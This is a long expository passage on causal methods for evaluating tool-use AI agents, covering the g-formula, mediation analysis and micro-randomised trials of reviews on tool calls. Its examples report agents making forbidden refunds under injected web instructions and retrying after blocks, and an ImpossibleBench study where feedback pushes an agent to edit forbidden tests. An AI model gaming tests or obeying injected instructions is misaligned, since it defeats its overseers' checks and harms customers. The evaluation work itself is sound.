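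*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, applies the question to agents more like the shop's. It measures groundedness, meaning whether the evidence supports the final answer. It keeps the evidence fixed and compares answers given with visible reasoning, edited reasoning and no reasoning. This shows how the reasoning affects the answer, but to find out how much of a retriever's effect passes through the reasoning, an evaluator would also have to change what the retriever returns.

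Editing a mediator can change how the model uses it. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) changed single numbers in the written arithmetic of GPT-OSS-20B, and the model's next output followed the change only 39.3% of the time on average. When the model could continue freely, it openly corrected the error in 73% of the 60 cases they checked by hand. But for one step they studied more closely, the model mostly followed the change when they made it in the network's middle layers instead of in the text. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model may detect an edit and stop relying on the edited step, so tests that edit the written reasoning can understate how much the model normally relies on it. Reasoning taken whole from another run is less likely to contain an obvious error, which may partly explain why Mouseli and Moayedi's swaps had such a strong effect.

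### When later steps respond

Mouseli and Moayedi examined one command at a time. In a longer run, the agent keeps working after the evaluator replaces the mediator, so it may undo the replacement. Suppose the shop removes the instructions from a web page, but the agent searches again and finds similar ones in 20% of the runs that should have had none. Instructions then appear in 24% of runs instead of 5%, and the refund rate is 6.8% instead of 2.2%. The evaluator would estimate a direct effect of +3.9 points, when the true effect is −0.7. To avoid this error, the evaluator has to repeat the replacement after every later web call.

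The evaluator can also pin the later steps, forcing each to repeat its action from the original run. Mahale defines a step's direct effect this way, but the pinned actions may no longer fit the changed run. For example, the evaluator might replace a passage that allows a refund with one that forbids it, but still force the model to propose the refund. The measured effect then comes from a run that the agent would rarely produce.

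Mahale measured this in a simple simulation without a language model, in which a later step followed an earlier one 90% of the time. The later step would have chosen its pinned action only about 10% of the time when the evaluator's intervention changed the earlier step, and 90% of the time when the intervention left it unchanged. Averaging the two cases gives about 50% however closely the later step follows the earlier one, so the average is useless as a warning. Mahale reports the cases separately and does not treat the indirect effect as a precise estimate when the pinned action is implausible after a change.

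To decide whether to use the filter, the shop should replace the instructions throughout the run and let the agent respond freely, because that is what would happen with the filter in use.

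## Dynamic confounding: why sequences of decisions mislead

When an agent responds freely, its early actions change the situation in which it makes later choices. If that situation also predicts how the run will turn out, an evaluator who ignores it will get a wrong answer, and may still get one after adjusting for it in the usual way. Medical statisticians have had methods for this dynamic confounding since the 1980s. One of their standard examples, cited in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, is the HIV drug zidovudine. A patient's CD4 immune cell count influences whether doctors prescribe the drug and also predicts survival, but earlier doses have already changed the count.

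### The search-and-lookup example

Suppose half of the shop's requests are hard, but the log doesn't record which. A coin flip determines whether the agent starts with a policy search. The agent may then get stuck, which the log records, and may call the account lookup.

| | Easy requests | Hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gets stuck without policy search | 40% | 80% |
| Gets stuck with policy search | 20% | 60% |
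| Succeeds without account lookup | 80% | 40% |
| Succeeds with account lookup | 90% | 50% |

The agent calls the lookup in 80% of runs where it is stuck and in 20% of runs where it is not. The lookup adds 10 percentage points to the success rate of any request. If the shop fixes whether the agent looks up the account, the search has no effect on success. In 2,000 runs, the log would on average show the following.

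| Policy search | Stuck | Account lookup | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 480 | 304 | 63.3% |
| No | Yes | No | 120 | 64 | 53.3% |
| No | No | Yes | 80 | 64 | 80.0% |
| No | No | No | 320 | 224 | 70.0% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 320 | 192 | 60.0% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 80 | 40 | 50.0% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 120 | 92 | 76.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 480 | 320 | 66.7% |

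Runs with a lookup succeeded 652 times in 1,000, and runs without one succeeded 648 times in 1,000. The lookup seems to add only 0.4 percentage points because the agent mostly uses a lookup when it is stuck, and it gets stuck more often on hard requests.

Comparing only runs in the same state gives the right answer for the lookup, which adds 10 points in every such comparison, but it makes the policy search look harmful. Runs with a search did 3.3 points worse, whether or not the agent was stuck and whether or not it used the lookup. A regression on search, stuck and lookup would fit all eight success rates exactly and still produce this false effect, so the shop might remove a harmless component.

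The error arises because both the search and the difficulty of the request affect whether the agent gets stuck. If an agent is stuck even though it has searched the policy, the request is probably hard. Among stuck runs, 67% of those without the search (400 of 600) and 75% of those with it (300 of 400) involve hard requests. Among runs that are not stuck, the shares are 25% and 33%. In both states, the share of hard requests is 8.3 points higher with the search. Hard requests succeed 40 points less often, so this difference lowers the search group's success rate by 3.3 points (8.3% of 40).

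*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives this as one of two reasons why ordinary adjustment fails here. The other is that holding the state fixed removes any part of the earlier action's effect that passes through the state. The search has such an effect if the shop lets the agent decide whether to use the lookup. Success is 65.6% without the search and 64.4% with it, a total effect of −1.2 points. An agent that has searched gets stuck less often, so it uses the lookup in 44% of runs instead of 56%. Each lookup raises the chance of success by 10 points, so losing it in 12% of runs lowers the success rate by 1.2 points, which is the whole effect.

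The evaluator therefore can't use the same list of control variables for both measurements, because the list must include the state when measuring the effect of the lookup and exclude it when measuring the effect of the search.

### The g-formula

James Robins published a solution in 1986, now called the g-formula ("g" for "generalised"). For two decisions A₁ and A₂ with a state L between them, it is

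E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σₗ P(L = l | A₁ = a₁) × E[Y | A₁ = a₁, L = l, A₂ = a₂]

The first factor is the share of runs that reach the state after the first decision, and the second is the success rate in one row of the log. Ordinary adjustment would use the overall share of stuck runs, 50%, for every combination. The g-formula uses 60% without the search and 40% with it, so it accounts for the search's effect on whether a run gets stuck.

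| Policy search | Account lookup | Stuck runs + other runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 0.6 × 63.3% + 0.4 × 80.0% | 70% |
| Yes | Yes | 0.4 × 60.0% + 0.6 × 76.7% | 70% |
| No | No | 0.6 × 53.3% + 0.4 × 70.0% | 60% |
| Yes | No | 0.4 × 50.0% + 0.6 × 66.7% | 60% |

These are the true values. The lookup adds 10 points, and the search adds nothing.

The errors can be much larger than in this example. Shinozaki and Suzuki (2020), in *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures*, constructed a population of 15,000 patients in which two rounds of treatment lower the risk of a bad outcome from 66% to 48%. In a raw comparison, the risk is 12 percentage points higher for patients treated twice than for patients never treated. Ordinary adjustment shows almost no effect, while the g-formula recovers the true reduction of 18 points.

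The g-formula relies on a condition called sequential exchangeability. At each decision, among runs with the same recorded history, the option taken must be unrelated to how the run would turn out under each option. The example meets this condition even though nobody recorded how hard the requests were, because the search depends only on a coin flip and the lookup depends only on whether the agent is stuck. The condition would fail if the agent also based the lookup on signs of difficulty in the customer's wording that the evaluator did not record. Randomising the lookup as well would guarantee the condition, and Sawarni and colleagues took this approach with reviews of tool calls.

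The method also needs positivity at every decision. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital protocol under which a creatinine level above 3.0 always triggers dialysis. If the shop's agent always called the lookup when stuck, the log would have no stuck runs without a lookup, and neither 60% in the table could be calculated.

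We can use the same log to evaluate rules as well as fixed actions. If the agent used the lookup whenever it was stuck and never otherwise, success would be 0.6 × 63.3% + 0.4 × 70.0% = 66% without the search and 0.4 × 60.0% + 0.6 × 66.7% = 64% with it. So the effect of the search depends on the rule the agent then follows for using the lookup.

| What happens at the lookup decision | Effect of the policy search |
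|---|---|
| Always look up, or never | 0 |
| Agent decides as it does now | −1.2 points |
| Look up only when stuck | −2.0 points |

In a real agent, the state is a long text instead of a yes or no, and hardly any two runs have the same one. The evaluator has to summarise it, for instance by the number of failed calls so far, and use statistical models in place of the eight success rates. Shinozaki and Suzuki describe two ways to do this. In the first, the evaluator models how each state follows from the history, then simulates many runs with the decisions fixed. In the second, the evaluator works backwards from the last decision, predicting the outcome from the full history with that decision set to the chosen option, then using the predictions as the outcome for the decision before.

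A team with a working test system can avoid these models by forcing the decisions in new runs and letting the agent produce the states itself. The g-formula is most useful for runs that already exist or cost too much to repeat.

### Weighting and marginal structural models

Inverse probability weighting gives the same answers without modelling the state. It weights each run by 1 divided by the probability of the decisions made in it, given the state at the time. Arena's weights for randomised configurations work on the same principle, but here the probability of the second decision depends on what happened after the first. A run has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.8) = 2.5 if the agent did the usual thing for its state, and 1/(0.5 × 0.2) = 10 if it did the unusual thing.

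| Policy search | Account lookup | Stuck runs after weighting | Other runs after weighting | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 480 × 2.5 = 1,200 | 80 × 10 = 800 | 1,400 of 2,000 |
| No | No | 120 × 10 = 1,200 | 320 × 2.5 = 800 | 1,200 of 2,000 |
| Yes | Yes | 320 × 2.5 = 800 | 120 × 10 = 1,200 | 1,400 of 2,000 |
| Yes | No | 80 × 10 = 800 | 480 × 2.5 = 1,200 | 1,200 of 2,000 |

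The success rates are again 70% and 60%. *Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa* describes the weighted data as a "pseudopopulation" in which confounders and treatment are no longer associated. In the table, 60% of the weighted runs without a search and 40% of those with a search are stuck, whether or not the agent used the lookup. The lookup no longer depends on the state, but the search still changes the state. In longer runs, more probabilities are multiplied together, so a few runs can get very large weights.

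The number of combinations also grows quickly. Two yes-or-no decisions give four success rates to estimate, and ten give 1,024. A marginal structural model reduces the number by assuming a simple pattern, such as

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = β₀ + β₁a₁ + β₂a₂

The model is "marginal" because it averages over the states and "structural" because it describes potential outcomes instead of observed ones. A regression on the weighted runs gives the true values, β₀ = 0.60, β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.10.

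Shinozaki and Suzuki warn against confusing this structural model with the model that supplies the weights, since either can be wrong when the other is right. If the shop assumed that every tool call has the same effect, the regression would estimate 5 points each for the search and the lookup, even if the weights were right. In the 15,000 patients, where the two treatments lower the risk by 14 and 4 points, the same assumption gives 9 points for both. When Shinozaki and Suzuki used the right structural model but too simple a model of who received the second treatment, they got 11.9 and 4.5 points.

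A marginal structural model can't generally show how the effect of a decision varies with the state at that moment. This is a serious limitation for a shop deciding when the agent should use the lookup. A third method from Robins, g-estimation, fits a "structural nested model" of the blip effect, which is the effect of one decision given the history so far. In the example, the blip effect of the lookup is 10 points in both states. Shinozaki and Suzuki consider this method theoretically superior but note that epidemiologists rarely use it, probably because it is harder to understand.

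### When the first action changes a confounder of the mediator

The same structure complicates mediation analysis. Suppose the shop wants to know how much of the policy search's effect passes through account lookups, the mediator in this case. Being stuck influences lookups and is itself changed by the search. If being stuck also affects success other than through lookups, it confounds the relationship between the mediator and the outcome.

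The problem is easier to see in a simpler agent with no hidden differences in difficulty. The policy search lowers the share of stuck runs from 60% to 20%. As before, the agent calls the lookup in 80% of stuck runs and 20% of others. A stuck agent succeeds 40% of the time without a lookup and 90% with one. An agent that isn't stuck succeeds 90% of the time either way. Overall, the agent succeeds in 84% of runs without the search and 88% with it, so the total effect of the search is +4 percentage points.

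The natural effects also require the success rate with the search on but the lookups as they would have been without it. This rate depends on which requests get stuck with the search on and which get stuck with it off, and different combinations can produce the same fall from 60% to 20%.

| | Search never gets a request stuck | Search gets some requests stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck with or without search | 20% | 0% |
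| Stuck only without search | 40% | 60% |
| Stuck only with search | 0% | 20% |
| Never stuck | 40% | 20% |
| Success with search on and lookups as without it | 88% | 82% |
| Natural direct effect | +4 points | −2 points |
| Natural indirect effect | 0 | +6 points |

In the right-hand column, the requests that get stuck with the search would not have gotten stuck without it. The agent would have used the lookup for only 20% of them, so half of them would succeed. The overall success rate would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%.

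The direct effect is positive in one column and negative in the other, but both columns predict the same results for any test that runs each request once, even if the shop records every stuck run and randomises both the search and the lookup. More data from such tests would therefore not show which column is right. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) proved in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* that this problem arises whenever a variable changed by the first action affects the outcome both through the mediator and around it. They call such a variable a "recanting witness", because calculating the direct effect requires it to take one value on the path through the mediator and another on the path around it. Here the agent has to be as stuck as it would be without the search when it decides on the lookup, and as stuck as it would be with the search when it solves the problem.

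Avin and colleagues give the example of AZT (zidovudine). In their model, the drug can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Pneumonia also affects survival directly, so no set of experiments can isolate the drug's effect through antibiotics. The headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so the effect through painkillers can be measured. Avin and colleagues also proved that if the variables in the graph have no hidden common causes, a recanting witness is the only obstacle to measuring such effects.

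*Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* says that studies of health inequality almost never satisfy this condition, because social circumstances influence nearly everything that follows. Studies of agents probably do no better, since everything that enters the context after an agent's first action may be a result of that action.

The shop can still measure the missing number directly by copying the lookup decision from a run without the search into a run with it, as it did with untrusted instructions. But this becomes awkward in long runs, where one version may make that decision three times and the other seven, so there is no matching decision to copy.

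### Interventional effects

VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins proposed a substitute in 2014. Instead of giving each request the mediator value it would have had, the evaluator draws a value at random from the values that occur under the chosen setting. If G(r) is such a draw with the search set to r, the effects are

interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

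The evaluator can measure these effects despite a recanting witness, because doing so doesn't require knowing how the same request would have behaved under both settings. Using Zhou and Wodtke's formula, the evaluator averages the success rates over the distribution of the state under one setting and, separately, the distribution of the mediator under the other. The simpler agent uses the lookup in 56% of runs without the search and 32% with it, which gives these results.

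| Policy search | Random lookups | Stuck runs + other runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | In 56% of runs | 0.6 × 68% + 0.4 × 90% | 76.8% |
| On | In 56% of runs | 0.2 × 68% + 0.8 × 90% | 85.6% |
| On | In 32% of runs | 0.2 × 56% + 0.8 × 90% | 83.2% |

The direct effect is +8.8 points and the indirect effect is −2.4. They add up to +6.4 points, but the total effect is +4. When lookups are random, they no longer depend on whether the agent is stuck, so this agent does worse than the real one, particularly without the search.

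The indirect effect also no longer has its usual meaning. In *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, Miles (2022) argues that a measure of mediation should meet the "sharp null criterion", meaning it should be zero if no individual has an indirect effect. The interventional indirect effect can violate this criterion in the simpler agent. Suppose the search never gets a request stuck, as in the left-hand column of the earlier table, and the agent always makes the same lookup decision for the same request in the same state. Requests that are stuck with the search would also have been stuck without it, so their lookups don't change. For all other requests, the lookup makes no difference. No request therefore has an indirect effect, but the interventional indirect effect is −2.4 points.

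Miles examines extra assumptions that would restore the usual meaning, and finds that most of them also make the natural effect measurable, so no substitute is needed. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) proposes other measures based on changing the information that passes along each arrow of the graph, and proves that they satisfy a version of the criterion.

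Interventional effects are still useful for predicting what would happen if the agent used the lookup at a given rate regardless of its state. This could help the shop plan a random quota on calls to an expensive tool. Interventional effects also don't mislead if the mediator has the same effect in every state. In the original search-and-lookup example, the lookup always adds 10 points, so the interventional direct effect is 0, the indirect effect is −1.2, and the two add up to the total effect.

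### Mediators that recur at every step

An agent may call the lookup, or read untrusted instructions, many times in one run. Two 2017 papers extend interventional effects to such repeated mediators. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen draw the mediators without regard to the run's current state. Zheng and van der Laan draw each mediator from its distribution given the history so far, and their direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect.

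The choice of method can reverse the conclusion. In the search-and-lookup example, the first method assigns the whole −1.2 points to the indirect effect, because the search makes lookups rarer. The second method counts an effect as indirect only if it comes from a change in how the agent decides in a given state. A stuck agent uses the lookup 80% of the time with or without the search, so this method assigns the whole −1.2 points to the direct effect. An evaluator who reports that "none of the effect passes through lookups" has to say which method produced the result.

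*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds on the second method for processes that have an outcome at every step. It compares two rules for choosing actions and splits the difference in their average outcomes into four parts. Suppose a shop is considering letting its agent use the web more freely, and the mediator is untrusted instructions. The four parts are then as follows.

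| Part | Path to the outcome at the current step |
|---|---|
| Immediate direct effect | The current web call, apart from any instructions it brings in |
| Immediate mediated effect | The current web call, through the instructions it brings in |
| Delayed direct effect | Earlier web calls, through other changes to the state of the run |
| Delayed mediated effect | Earlier web calls, through the instructions they brought in and the state that resulted |

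Ge and colleagues applied this to a study in which medical interns received phone messages meant to improve their mood, partly through more exercise and sleep. Both delayed effects were statistically significant and made up most of the total effect, while neither immediate effect was significant. If agents behave similarly, an evaluator who checks only the step after a tool call will miss most of the call's effect.

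The method assumes that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future. For an agent, such a state would include the full context and the contents of every database it has changed, so in practice the evaluator has to use a summary, which may omit something that matters. The method also averages over an unlimited number of steps, which suits an agent that monitors orders all year better than one that answers a customer in eight steps.

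### Runs of different lengths

An evaluator who never adjusts for the state can still introduce the same error by choosing which runs to compare. Suppose that in the search-and-lookup example, only stuck runs last beyond step five, and the shop compares success rates only among those runs.

| | Without policy search | With policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that last beyond step five | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
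| Share of these with hard requests | 67% | 75% |
| Success rate | 61.3% | 58.0% |

The search again seems to lower the success rate by 3.3 points. It let 200 requests finish early, half of them easy, so the remaining requests are harder on average. If the search never causes a request to get stuck, the 400 requests that had long runs with the search would also have had long runs without it. These requests succeed 58.0% of the time with or without the search. But the shop can identify them only by running every request with and without the search, and even then chance will affect which runs are long.

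Medical researchers have this problem with patients who die during a study. *A Causal Mediation Model for Longitudinal Mediators and Survival Outcomes* (2021), which analyses data on wild baboons, points out that researchers can only measure an animal that is still alive, so survival up to each measurement is a confounder that the treatment may have changed. *Causal mediation analysis for longitudinal and survival data in continuous time* (2025) adds that survival outcomes make it harder even to define natural effects. In the shop, a run without the web might end at step six and a run on the same request with the web at step fifteen. The natural direct effect would then need the instructions that the shorter run received at step ten, a step it never reached.

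This kind of selection can enter an evaluation unnoticed. Errors per step, the average quality of the tenth action, and the success rate of runs that needed a second search all exclude some runs, and the component under test affects which ones. Arena's first error-recovery score had this problem. A step limit can also cause it. If web retrieval makes runs longer and the evaluator drops runs that reach the limit, the results will omit more failures from the version with web retrieval.

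To measure a component that acts from the start, the shop should count every run it began, including the outcomes of runs that finished early. To measure a decision at step ten, it can randomise that decision among the runs that get there. The resulting groups are comparable because runs are assigned to them only after reaching step ten. The result applies only to requests that reach step ten under the current design. If the shop later adds a policy search that resolves the easier requests sooner, the requests that reach a review at step ten will be harder, and the review's effect may change even though the review itself has not.

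## Testing action-selection rules by randomising inside the run

Randomising a single decision shows the effect of that decision only. If a program instead randomly decides whether each refund the model proposes gets a review, the same set of runs can show where a review helps, where it does harm and which review rule would work best. Medical researchers call this design a micro-randomised trial.

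### Many coin flips per person

*Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) proposed the design for phone apps that encourage healthy behaviour. An ordinary trial, which gives half the participants the app, shows whether the app works as a whole. A factorial trial also shows which components work, but neither kind of trial shows when the app should send a message.

Their example was HeartSteps, an app meant to get inactive people walking. Five times a day for 42 days, the app suggested some activity with 40% probability. This gave 210 randomised decisions per person, and the researchers could count the steps each person took in the hour after each one. They could compare the same person at times with and without a suggestion, so they needed far fewer participants than a factorial trial would have needed.

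Some actions can't be randomised at certain moments. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a participant who is driving. The app never sends suggestions then, so the trial provides no evidence about their effect on drivers. Similarly, with live customers, the shop could hardly release a €2,000 refund at random, so it would randomise only smaller refunds and learn nothing about large ones. Qian and colleagues also advise giving burdensome options a lower probability, because people stop noticing messages that come too often.

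Step count in the next hour is a short-term outcome, whereas an agent's evaluator usually cares about how the whole run ends. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) extends the analysis to outcomes measured at the end of a trial. In HeartSteps, early suggestions seemed to affect lasting habits more than later ones did.

### The same design in an agent

Sawarni and colleagues applied the design to agents as follows:

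1. Define in advance which decisions are eligible, such as every tool call the model proposes.
2. When an eligible decision comes up, pause the run and save the proposal and the history so far.
3. Choose between the intervention and the control at random, with a known probability (50% in their experiments).
4. Carry out the choice and let the agent continue until the next eligible decision.
5. Score the run when it ends.

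The evaluator doesn't need to fork runs or see inside the model. The coin flips also remove confounding by earlier decisions.

Step 2 has to come before step 3. Suppose the shop wants to measure the effect of reviewing refund proposals, and a reviewer replaces some refunds with an account lookup. If the shop sorted decisions by the call the agent finally executed, the replaced refunds would drop out of the reviewed group, while similar proposals would stay in the control group.

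In two of the three experiments, the intervention was a review by GPT-6 Luna. In the customer-service experiment, the reviewer received the store's policy, the tool descriptions, the conversation and the agent's proposed call, but couldn't query the database. It could approve the call, replace it with another, or suggest a question for the customer. In the control condition, the agent executed its call without review. A reviewer that can replace a call does part of the agent's work, so these results don't apply to a rule that can only approve or block calls.

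### Three effects of the same review

The retry example from earlier shows how the possible effects differ. Every forbidden refund goes through unless it is reviewed, and half the time the model tries once more after the first block. If the shop flips a coin at every proposal to decide whether to review it, 1,000 runs contain 1,000 first proposals, of which 500 get a review. These lead to 250 second proposals, of which 125 get a review. The agent therefore makes 625 forbidden payments, 500 from first proposals and 125 from second ones.

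As before, the blip effect of a review, with history h and continuation rule π, is

b(h; π) = E[Yₜ(1; π) − Yₜ(0; π) | Hₜ = h]

Let g be the coin-flip rule, π₀ the rule of never reviewing, and G a group of decisions such as all refund proposals. Sawarni and colleagues estimate three quantities:

- blip effect with later decisions still randomised: the average of b(h; g) over the decisions in G
- blip effect with no later intervention: the average of b(h; π₀) over the same decisions
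- policy gain: V(π_G) − V(π₀), where V is the average outcome of whole runs and π_G reviews every decision in G and no others

In the example, with Y = 1 for a forbidden payment, the blip effects in percentage points are as follows.

| | First proposal | Second proposal | Average over the 1,250 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later reviews randomised | −75 | −100 | −80 |
| No later reviews | −50 | −100 | −60 |

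Reviewing every proposal lowers the share of runs with a forbidden payment from 100% to 0%, so the policy gain is −100 points. The blip effects add up to only −75 points (1.25 proposals per run × −60). The other 25 points are missing because the coin-flip runs contain 250 second proposals, whereas a shop that reviewed everything would get 500.

The other blip effect gives 1.25 × (−80) = −100, which is correct only by coincidence. If the shop had reviewed 20% of proposals instead of half, the total would have been −70.

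Qian shows more generally why this kind of effect depends on the probability of intervening. For example, interventions in quick succession may weaken each other, and an intervention can remove later opportunities to intervene. Suppose a review now raises success by 6 points but makes a later reviewable proposal 40 points less likely, and a later review would have added 5 points. If a coin flip decides whether the shop reviews a later proposal, the measured effect is 6 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 5 points. If the shop always reviews later proposals, the effect is 6 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 points. An evaluator therefore has to report the probability of intervening along with the effect.

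### What the coin flips give directly

With a constant probability of review, the shop could estimate the first quantity by comparing the average outcomes of reviewed and unreviewed proposals. Sawarni and colleagues use a more precise method called augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW). A statistical model first predicts the success rate from the history, with a review, m(h, 1), and without one, m(h, 0). If e is the probability of a review and A is 1 for a review and 0 otherwise, each decision gets the score

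D = m(h, 1) − m(h, 0) + (A / e) × [Y − m(h, 1)] − ((1 − A) / (1 − e)) × [Y − m(h, 0)]

and the estimate is the average score in the group. Here is one refund proposal, with Y now standing for success.

| Predicted with review | Predicted without | Review? | Success? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes | 0.10 + (1 / 0.5) × (1 − 0.70) = 0.70 |

If the run had failed, the score would have been −1.30. Without a review, it would have been −0.70 for a success and 1.30 for a failure. A single score means little, but the average is right even when the predictions are wrong. Suppose the true success rate with a review is 80%, not 70%. Reviewed proposals then average 0.8 × 0.70 − 0.2 × 1.30 = 0.30, and unreviewed ones average −0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 1.30 = 0.10. Half the proposals get a review, so the overall average is 0.20, which is the true effect.

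Good predictions make the estimate more precise by accounting for some of the difference between easy and hard runs. To avoid misleading results, Sawarni and colleagues make the predictions for each run with models trained on other runs. They also add up the scores within each run before calculating the confidence interval, because all decisions in a run share one outcome.

### What needs a model as well

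The other two quantities are harder to estimate because few runs happen to follow the rule of interest. For example, a run with ten eligible proposals has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having none of them reviewed. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use g-estimation to fit structural nested models of the blip effect.

Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, explain the method as peeling off the effects of treatments one at a time, starting with the last. In the retry example, the steps are:

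1. Compare the second proposals. All 125 unreviewed ones led to a payment and none of the 125 reviewed ones did, so the blip effect is −100 points.
2. Remove that effect from the outcomes. Without the second review, the 125 runs that had one would also have ended in a payment, so count them as payments.
3. Compare the first proposals using the corrected outcomes. Of the 500 runs with a first review, 125 + 125 = 250 now count as payments, or 50%. Without a first review the figure is 100%, so the blip effect is −50 points.

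This is the effect with no later reviews, although the experiment never switched later reviews off. The average outcome under any rule π follows from

V(π) = E[Y + Σₜ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ) × b(Hₜ; π)]

where the average is over the randomised runs. For the rule of never reviewing, the 625 actual payments rise by 500 × 0.5 for the first reviews and 125 × 1 for the second ones, which gives 1,000 payments in 1,000 runs, as it should.

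The example needs no assumptions about the blip effect because it has only two kinds of history, but in a real agent almost every history is unique. For the customer-service agent, Sawarni and colleagues therefore assumed that the blip effect was a weighted sum of 24 features, such as which tool the model proposed and whether an earlier call had failed. The weights could differ between four phases of the conversation. To fit the weights, they adapted an algorithm from *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation* (2020), which allows machine learning to make the supporting predictions.

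The AIPW estimates of the blip effect with later reviews randomised depend on the design of the experiment. Estimates of the policy gain and of the blip effect with no later reviews also depend on the model of the blip effect. If that model is wrong, their confidence intervals can miss the true values however many runs there are. Checking the model against the AIPW estimates helps, but a model can fit them well and still be wrong for another continuation rule.

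Qian considers structural nested models impractical for phone trials with hundreds of decisions per person, unless researchers make assumptions that are unlikely to hold. The models are better suited to agents with shorter runs. Vansteelandt and Joffe argue that g-estimation works better than weighting when one option is very rare in some situations, because those situations contribute little to the estimate.

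### Where reviews helped

Sawarni and colleagues ran the design on three existing benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Agents | Randomised runs per agent | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Retail (customer service) | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2,280 | Review of a tool call |
| ToolSandbox (tasks on a simulated phone) | GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3,096 | Review of a tool call |
| ImpossibleBench (programming) | Qwen3.5 Flash | 1,218 | Feedback urging the agent to break a rule |

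In τ-bench Retail, reviewing GPT-5 nano's tool calls made it more likely to complete the task, whether the calls read data or changed it. Among individual tools, the interval for the effect was above zero for cancelling an order and for changing its items, but included zero for changing the payment. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that read data had almost no effect on average, but reviewing calls for a customer's account details helped.

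They then checked the policy gains for GPT-5 nano by running nine policies directly, each of which reviewed only one kind of call, with 456 new runs per policy. Both methods gave positive gains over never reviewing for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell inside the statistical model's 95% interval for eight. The direct check took 4,104 runs, while the statistical model used only the 2,280 randomised runs, which the shop could reuse to evaluate a tenth policy.

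This is encouraging, but the check would not catch small errors. The difference between two sets of 456 runs is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so the model could be wrong by several points without clearly conflicting with the results. The 2,280 runs are also ten repeats of 228 tasks, half of which are variants of the other half. The intervals are calculated as if every run were independent, so they may be too narrow for new tasks.

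The outcome in ToolSandbox is a score for how closely the agent's calls and results match the task's requirements. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls in the "time and calculations" group raised the score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8) with later reviews randomised. Within that group, reviewing calls to a tool that builds a timestamp from a date and time raised the score by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

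### Where bad feedback does most harm

An evaluator can also randomise a harmful input to find where an agent is most vulnerable. In ImpossibleBench, the agent has up to six attempts to write a program that passes a set of tests. In half the runs, the tests contradicted each other, so an honest agent should report the problem. After each of the first five failed attempts, Sawarni and colleagues randomly gave the agent either a neutral note or one encouraging it to edit the tests, even though its instructions forbade editing them.

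| Situation when the note arrives | Added violations (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| After the first failure | +3.3 points (0.6 to 6.1) |
| After the fifth failure, one attempt left | +9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9) |
| Fewer than half the tests pass | +0.3 points (−1.7 to 2.2) |
| At least 80% of the tests pass, but not all | +5.7 points (2.3 to 9.2) |

Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the agent is easier to steer when it has few attempts left or few failing tests. The evidence is stronger for few failing tests. If we treat the estimates as independent, the 5.4-point gap between the last two rows is clearly larger than chance would explain, but the 6.1-point gap between the first two is not.

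Besides the number of attempts left, the first two rows differ in which runs they include and in what happens afterwards. Only runs that have failed five times reach the second row, and these probably include more of the contradictory tests. A run that gets a neutral note after its first failure may also get a harmful one after a later failure, and if it fails four more times, the chance of at least one harmful note is 94%. This makes the two groups more alike and probably shrinks the measured effect of the first note. The note after the fifth failure is the last one. To compare the two moments fairly, the shop would use the blip effect with no later intervention, which needs the model.

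### Rare tools and many comparisons

A micro-randomised trial collects evidence about a tool only when the model proposes using it. In ToolSandbox, Claude Haiku 5.5 never proposed a call to convert seconds into hours and minutes, and GPT-5 nano proposed it so rarely that the intervals for the effect of reviewing the call ranged from substantial harm to substantial benefit.

Suppose the shop's agent succeeds about 60% of the time and proposes a refund at most once per run. To measure the effect of reviewing refunds to within 5 percentage points, the shop needs about 1,480 refund proposals. If only 5% of requests lead to one, that takes nearly 30,000 runs. As with rare failures, the shop would do better to choose requests that usually lead to a refund proposal.

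Common tools raise a different problem, because many effects are tested at once. Sawarni and colleagues report results for 49 overlapping groups of calls in ToolSandbox, with 95% intervals that aren't adjusted for the number of groups. If reviews had no effect on any of 49 independent groups, there would still be a 71% chance of at least one interval lying entirely above zero. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. This widens the interval for the timestamp tool from (1.2, 12.6) to about (−2.7, 16.5), which includes zero.

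The largest of many estimates is also probably too large, because of the same selection bias that affects Liu's best combinations. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge they did not correct for multiple comparisons, and suggest using the results to choose targets for a separate trial.

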